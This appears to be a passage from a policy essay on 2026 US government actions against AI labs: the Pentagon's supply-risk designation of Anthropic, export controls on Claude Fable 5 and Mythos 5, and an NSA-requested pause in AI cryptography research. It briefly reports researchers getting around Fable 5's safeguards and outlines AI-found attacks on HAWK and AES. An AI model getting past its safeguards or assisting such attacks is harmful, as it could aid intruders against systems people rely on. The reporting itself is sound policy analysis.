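The judges in Washington deferred far more to the military. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly. At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

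On September 25, Katsas and Rao ruled for the government, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. The majority also rejected the claims of retaliation and denial of due process. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Katsas considered it part of the Secretary's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology.

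The majority and Lin disagreed partly because the statutes differ. A domestic company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The 2018 act also lets the department skip advance notice in urgent cases, and the majority accepted that this case was urgent. These differences do not explain why the two courts disagreed about the First Amendment, since Hegseth made both designations at the same time and after the same dispute.

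Critics say the majority read the act too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what might count as a risk. The concern is reasonable, because if distrust and an opaque product are enough to justify a designation, the department could designate almost any AI company that argued with it.

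Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal from Lin's court on hold in April to wait for the Washington case, and that appeal was still open in October.

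The department said in September that the designation stood. That is true of the designation under the 2018 act, which Lin had no power to review. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude again, but the Defense Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems.

### How rival labs responded

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

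If OpenAI's description is right, the department was willing to put limits much like Anthropic's in writing, as long as they did not go beyond existing law and policy. That condition was the main point in dispute, because Amodei thought the law on surveillance was out of date. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts in a personal capacity, and their employers did not join them.

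The department could obtain a capable model elsewhere, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. The FBI, by contrast, had needed AT&T's agreement in 1992. Anthropic's refusal could keep only its own models out of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

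## Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to stop Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreigners, and the company ended up withdrawing them from everyone. By contrast, no statute gave Hegseth the power to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic, as he tried to do in February.

### From a public rule to a private letter

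The Biden administration had tried to control AI models through an ordinary regulation. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports country by country and added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

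That left no published rule that singled out AI models, but officials do not need one to send an is-informed letter. The letter's requirement takes effect at once, and officials do not have to publish it, invite comments or apply the same standard to the company's rivals. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

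### The 18 days

On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and refused many requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners who would use it to defend software against attack.

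Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects press reports of what followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted the government, and two senior officials told Amodei by telephone that the NSA had verified the problem. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. If Sacks is right, officials went from a request to a binding order within three days of the model's release.

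Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered the company's foreign employees, including those in the United States.

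Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had finished by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was complying but considered the order a misunderstanding, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

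Lutnick justified the controls by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not set out the evidence. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same software flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon. This is good evidence that the incident itself gave foreign spies little they could not get elsewhere.

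It answers the broader worry less well. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Testers had found no general method of defeating those safeguards, but Anthropic expected someone would eventually find one.

The company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

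According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another developer announced the same day that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. That developer could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government impose export controls on two Anthropic models.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

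### The terms of release

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

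Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments:

- Government testers would get early access to any model that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and would show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It would assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research and government testing.
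- It would work with officials and other companies on a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic also trained a new filter against the method Amazon had reported, and it blocked that method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests.

Anthropic had been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years and wanted common rules for the industry, so many of these promises were easy for it to make. The main change was the penalty for breaking them. President Trump's order of June 2 had made early access voluntary for every developer, but Anthropic now risked another shutdown if Lutnick decided it was not cooperating. Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls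 on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. No federal statute required such approval. Kessler extended the warning to other labs in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the Internet and receives an answer. The weights stay on the provider's servers, typically in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered three things the government might claim to be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model.

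Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. The deemed-export rule applies to controlled technology and source code, and it does not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign. The rule could cover an Anthropic engineer on a temporary visa who works directly with the weights, but not a customer who never receives them. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

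Some answers might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any category of answer or any controlled item they would help someone make. To justify blocking a foreign lawyer from drafting a contract with Fable 5, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate harmless answers from dangerous ones.

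The letter's wording comes closest to a ban on access, which has the least support in earlier practice. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives neither its source code nor the underlying technology. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

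The government's best reply is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to object code. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy helps Anthropic, but the company had itself warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek were extracting its models' abilities through distillation. If distillation is much more practical than reconstructing source code, the government has a stronger case than the analogy implies.

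In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes a more general case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and are meant for things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. That is a good reason to put models on the control list, but it does not establish that answering a question exports the model.

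The order's breadth was also a problem. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process attached to that power. Kessler's later remarks about is-informed letters did not settle that question. On the published evidence, the government had a good claim over foreign employees who handled the weights, an arguable one over answers that assisted hacking, and a weak one over all foreign users.

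### Why Anthropic negotiated

A company has limited options for challenging an export order. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It also has to obey the order during the challenge. The Department of Justice has noted in a court filing that willfully violating an order under the act is a crime.

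One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. It was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, and it employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports, so the judge never ruled. The government had likewise relaxed its encryption rules before the appeals courts could settle Bernstein's and Karn's cases.

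Anthropic did not join Legion's suit, although it was already fighting the Defense Department in two courts. It said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic has not fully explained why it stayed out, but several differences between the two disputes make its choice understandable.

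In the defense dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to give up two restrictions that the company considered matters of principle. In June they wanted better safeguards and closer cooperation, which Anthropic could provide. Amodei had also argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though with protections against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's legal case was also less promising. Rozenshtein thought the export order, unlike the supply-chain-risk designation, had a plausible legal basis. Anthropic also had less direct evidence of retaliation, since Lutnick had signed the order, although Hegseth celebrated it publicly.

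A lawsuit might not have been faster either. Judge Lin had taken 17 days to grant an injunction in the spring, and the export controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials turning off its models again, could endanger those plans.

Negotiation restored the business but did not remove that risk. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

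### Comparison with encryption licensing

In the 1990s the export rules applied to every American company that sold encryption abroad, which gave the industry a common cause. Lutnick's letter applied only to Anthropic. Its rivals could keep selling their models, some of which apparently had the capability that had alarmed officials, and might win Anthropic's customers. The government therefore faced less organized opposition than it had over encryption, but the order was also less likely to keep the capability from foreign spies. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

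The government could enforce this order much more easily than a ban on PGP, whose users had their own copies. Anthropic ran Fable 5 as a service and could withdraw it from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. But running it as a service also weakened the legal case, because it was harder to argue that Anthropic had exported anything to customers who had no copies.

Americans lost access to the models in June because Anthropic found it impractical to serve them separately from foreigners. A similar problem had left many Americans with 40-bit browsers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that checking logins would not be enough, because a foreign employee's request can also reach a model through a company's internal tools or an automated agent.

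The two sets of controls also differed in how quickly they took effect and how visible the harm was. An encryption company could wait more than a year for a license, and much of the harm never became public because companies censored themselves. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, and the loss was public. Within 11 days, Bloomberg had published the letter, members of Congress had demanded an explanation, and a customer had sued. The administration had its own reason to keep the ban short, since a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

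## The NSA's request that AI labs pause cryptography research, late 2026

The June export order against Anthropic became public almost at once, but the government's next reported intervention, an NSA request that AI labs pause their cryptography research, stayed secret for weeks. The request concerned an ability that AI models had only recently gained. By Anthropic's account, language models took only a year to go from failing against the simplest ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

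### Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed. The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST had called for such proposals in 2022, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in a lattice could use it to attack such a scheme, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Mythos found such a symmetry, which reduced the work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 steps to about 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained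 impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and short keys were much of its appeal.

The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. The best known attack on seven rounds builds a huge table in advance and looks up values in it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. Mythos devised a fingerprint that was the same for all 256, so one lookup was enough. The fingerprint took longer to calculate, but with other savings the attack ran 200 to 800 times faster. It is still useless in practice, because the attacker must first get the target to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 chosen messages.

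Neither result endangered a system in use, but each cost only about $100,000 in computing, and neither researcher running the model was an expert in the relevant kind of cryptography. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the HAWK attack. It worked out the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its research to government and industry partners, and then published both methods in full. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately, and said that academia, government and industry should help answer that question.

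### What the government and the labs have confirmed

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, so programmers could not fix them by correcting their code. The companies said they had promptly told the government and that the public faced no immediate threat.

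Three days earlier, on December 2, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had jointly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's call the same day.

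Officials did not say which algorithms were weak. Outsiders first suspected a link to papers Anthropic had published on November 30 about the lattice mathematics behind two of NIST's new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to those papers, but the labs said in a joint statement that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers and did not affect the new standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also said the finding concerned other algorithms. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

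Engineers looked for clues in the NSA's guidance, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects their reactions. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that the very widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA might be safe for a while. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum machines. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda's reading is plausible, but neither the government nor the labs have confirmed it. Bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

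The labs said in their December 5 statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause in research. They defended testing models for this ability as best practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

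### Reports of a pause and new restrictions

Everything known about the pause comes from the press. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story emerged. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its models away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the *Times* report. On December 6, Reuters published an article, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and Axios published a column, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

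| Reported claim | Outlet | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency | *The New York Times* | The date and exact terms of the request |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paused | Reuters | Whether all did; Axios could not tell |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several AI models | Axios | The reasons, and whether officials gave orders or advice |
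| The NSA is considering new rules for AI-assisted cryptography | Reuters | Whether they would be binding, and who would enforce them |

Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had halted its work in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If that second claim is right, the lattice papers that Anthropic published on November 30 must describe earlier work or work that the pause did not cover.

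According to the same two people, the NSA had shared these proposals with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.

Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for work on its own contracts but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

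The claim about rejected models is the hardest to assess. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and sometimes slowed them, in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or connect each decision to cryptography. No federal statute requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model, so the companies may have agreed to hold some back.

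The NSA did not respond to Reuters, but on December 8 it disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That denial could be true even if the NSA had asked three companies to pause one narrow kind of research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to confirming the government's role. In a podcast released on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". According to the Reuters article in Geo News, he thought the government was right to decide how researchers conducted such work and who could see the results at each stage. His remarks support the reports that officials were directing this work. They also suggest that he went along willingly, which was not clear from the reports of a request.

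### The case for a pause

An unpublished attack can still be stolen. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the labs' work and use it to make its own progress against encryption. He wrote that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A pause would leave less for spies to steal and fewer people who knew about the work.

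Defenders also need time to replace their algorithms, and until they do, a new attack helps intruders more than it helps the owners of old devices. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw within days, but replacing an algorithm means finding every place that uses it. The NSA's release, quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), gives the example of the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software. Some devices cannot easily switch to a new algorithm while in service, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. Federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the transition. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have many engineers, expect to need until the first half of 2027.

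These are good reasons to keep the methods secret, but weaker reasons for a pause. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones, whereas replacing old equipment takes years. A pause could protect that equipment for long only if foreign researchers needed stolen American work to make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third lab with a similar model could too. Foreign researchers could also learn from the December 2 warning that there was something to find, and get an idea of where to look from Valsorda's analysis.

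The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A pause does not protect messages they have already collected. Only an earlier switch to stronger encryption would have protected those, and the labs' discoveries prompted the government to hurry the switch.

### The case against it

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose an attack on a system in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, wants the labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers to work together more closely. She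 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though her argument does not depend on it.

Her point applies especially to the replacements. The government wants everyone to adopt the new lattice-based standards quickly, and Anthropic's November papers left the company "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The attack in those papers would need a quantum computer of astronomical size, so it justifies continued testing rather than a delay in the switch. If the pause covered lattices, it would stop some of the most capable testers from examining the standards just as the country came to depend on them. The small team described by *The New York Times* could continue some of this work, but the HAWK attack shows how useful wider testing can be, because Mythos found the flaw before anyone had built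 HAWK into a product.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that the restrictions could work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans cannot. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and other independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

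The proposed clearances would affect foreign staff most. American AI companies, which employ experts from around the world, would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. The June export order had also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it restricted their access to two models, not to their own work.

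Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role. He told Reuters that with the agency, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as quoted by Wheatley. If the NSA saw every important discovery first, it could warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it could also exploit the weaknesses against foreign targets before anyone else knew about them. The Dual EC affair is good reason to worry about this. The December 2 warning is evidence on the other side, since the agency told everyone to change their encryption and will lose access to foreigners who follow the advice. VandeHei wrote that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. But the labs are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew about the weaknesses before it issued the warning.

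### Comparison with the voluntary review of the 1980s

In the 1970s NSA officials feared that civilians would publish codes the agency could not break, whereas in 2026 they reportedly feared that civilians would find ways to break codes the government and the public relied on. Strong public ciphers had created a conflict between the NSA's two missions, because they helped protect American communications but made foreign ones harder to read. With an unpublished attack, both missions are reasons for secrecy, at least until defenders have replaced the weak systems.

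It also changes what critics of secrecy will accept. Even Martin Hellman opposed publishing a fast factoring method without first warning the people at risk, and Goldwasser takes a similar view of disclosure. The dispute in 2026 is therefore more about who decides whether to keep an attack secret, and whether researchers must also stop looking for attacks, than about whether temporary secrecy is acceptable.

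The voluntary review that the Public Cryptography Study Group designed in 1980 gave much clearer answers to these questions:

| | Voluntary review, 1980s | Request and proposals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Authors who choose to take part | Labs, so far by their own choice; the proposals might require it |
| What they submit | Finished papers | Any significant discovery, under the proposals |
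| Research in the meantime | Continues | Reportedly stopped |
| Who decides on publication | The author and the journal | The labs, in "close consultation" with the government; who has the final say is unclear |
| Appeal | Advisory panel of five | None known |
| After a refusal | The author may publish | No penalty announced |
| What outsiders can see | The written procedure and a published dissent | Press reports and brief official statements |

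In the 1980s, an author could send a paper to the NSA and lose little time, because a journal could review it at the same time. A pause affects everything a lab might have discovered, including results that would have worried nobody. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

Refusing was also safer then. An academic who ignored the NSA's advice could publish and go back to teaching, although a researcher who wanted a government grant had more to lose. The reported request to the labs has no known legal force either. But Anthropic had a particular reason to agree, because the Commerce Department could restore June's export controls if it decided the company was not cooperating. Officials are not reported to have mentioned this power, and the labs may have agreed because they thought the danger was real. Google and OpenAI reportedly paused too,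 although neither was subject to the June order.

The greatest difference is that outsiders can learn less. The study group published its plan, and George Davida published his objections to it. In 2026 the public has seen neither the request nor the proposed rules. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the civilian agency in charge of the affected standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms, and did not link to it from its home page. He writes that the outside experts who know about the discoveries have, as he understands it, sworn to keep them secret, and would risk being shut out of the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. Davida could write his dissent because he held no clearance and had seen no secrets. Under the proposed rules, anyone who knew enough to judge the NSA's case would be unable to discuss it.

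## What researchers and companies learned about resisting and cooperating

The lessons of the cryptography wars depend on why the government relaxed its export controls in 2000. If officials feared losing in court, a single researcher with a good lawyer might do as well as Daniel Bernstein did. If they relaxed the controls because American companies were losing sales, a researcher without an industry on the same side has less reason to expect the same result.

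### Why the government relaxed its controls

The announcement of September 16, 1999, surprised even people who had campaigned for it. *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (McCullagh, 1999) noted the next day that Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about criminals' use of commercial encryption as recently as July. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), records what officials said but is poor evidence of their motives. Reno said in her prepared remarks that the new policy "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter asked whether she considered it a relaxation, she said no.

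For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people in 2021 who had worked on encryption policy in the 1990s about why the Clinton administration gave up key escrow. Most credited the computer industry, and only one thought it had little influence. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, officials preferred them to buy American products, which the government knew more about. Former officials have little to gain from saying that lobbyists beat them, so their testimony is more credible than that of the lobbyists in the same study.

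The industry's warning about lost sales could be effective even if it was inaccurate. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, thought companies might have found a way to sell escrowed products abroad, but he recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at their claim that they could not. Officials would not have trusted the NSA to study the market for them.

These interviews explain the 2000 rules only indirectly, because Jarvis and Martin date the end of key escrow to late 1997. Companies had complained about lost sales since the early 1990s, so their complaints alone do not explain why the government acted in 1999. Competition from Europe does not explain the timing either. The European Union announced the end of its own controls in June 2000, which explains the further American concessions that July but not the American announcement nine months earlier.

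Pressure from Congress fits the dates better, since the House was about to vote on a bill to end most of the controls. McCullagh doubted that this was the whole explanation, because senators could have blocked the bill and President Clinton had threatened to veto it. But John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told reporters that the Defense Department's main objection to the bill was that it would have abolished technical reviews before export and reports afterward. The administration kept both by changing the rules itself, so it had a good reason to act before the vote even if the bill was unlikely to become law.

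Vice President Al Gore's campaign for president is a weaker explanation. Diffie and Landau note that he needed Silicon Valley's support and that the encryption policy was unpopular there. But according to McCullagh, technology executives cared more about Internet taxes and their liability for the Year 2000 bug. Reno recalled about two meetings with Gore on encryption.

The government had also lost the appeal in Bernstein's case in May 1999, four months before the announcement. Dickie George of the NSA told Jarvis and Martin that court rulings were the main reason key escrow ended, while Bruce McConnell said that policy papers for senior officials never treated the lawsuits as important. But McConnell was talking about key escrow, which the administration gave up when it had lost only in trial courts, so his account does not cover how officials reacted to the appeal. The new rules let programmers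 post open-source code after notifying the government, which removed most of Bernstein's complaint. The government then used the change to avoid a further ruling. The lawsuits therefore probably explain the special treatment of source code better than they explain the freedom to sell finished products.

Free software made the old rules harder to enforce, because they were written for programs controlled by an identifiable company. Diffie and Landau point out that foreign programmers could easily add encryption to an open-source operating system exported from the United States without it. But few officials seem to have worried about PGP, the best-known free encryption program. Even its admirers found it hard to use, and Bruce McConnell called it "background noise". Baker said the NSA would happily have let amateurs write encryption programs if every company with more than $10 million in annual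 sales had agreed not to, because the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

The government was also divided. Officials had publicly justified controls by citing terrorists and drug dealers, and their proposals came to emphasize court-ordered access for the police. Diffie and Landau argue that this gave the intelligence agencies, which wanted to collect foreign messages in bulk, less reason to support the proposals. The Defense Department also bought a lot of commercial software and wanted it to be secure, but companies would not build strong encryption into ordinary products until they could export them.

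*The New York Times* reported that the White House had overruled the intelligence agencies. Hamre disputed this, saying the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy. He had an obvious reason to deny a defeat, but the policy's terms partly support him. Companies still needed licenses to sell to foreign governments, and when a reporter asked why, Commerce Secretary William Daley began to talk about foreign policy before Hamre interrupted to say, "Because we insisted on it."

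Some people suspect that the NSA gave up export controls because it had found other ways to read encrypted messages. Hamre said the military would need new tools, that reports on exports would help it develop them, and that he could not discuss parts of the budget. Chalmers, a trade journalist, described the change as a bargain in which the Defense Department got $500 million for surveillance, though Hamre gave no figure at the briefing. In 2013 Ball, Borger and colleagues reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had begun investing billions of dollars in a secret campaign against Internet encryption in 2000, the year the new rules took effect. The timing gives the suspicion some support, but the agency could equally have started the campaign because it had lost the argument over controls.

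The evidence fits a combination of causes. Commercial pressure had made the controls hard to defend, the bill in Congress gave officials a reason to act quickly, and the Defense Department could accept a change that preserved reviews, reports and its say over sales to governments. Nobody has published the internal papers that would show how much each cause mattered.

### Who won?

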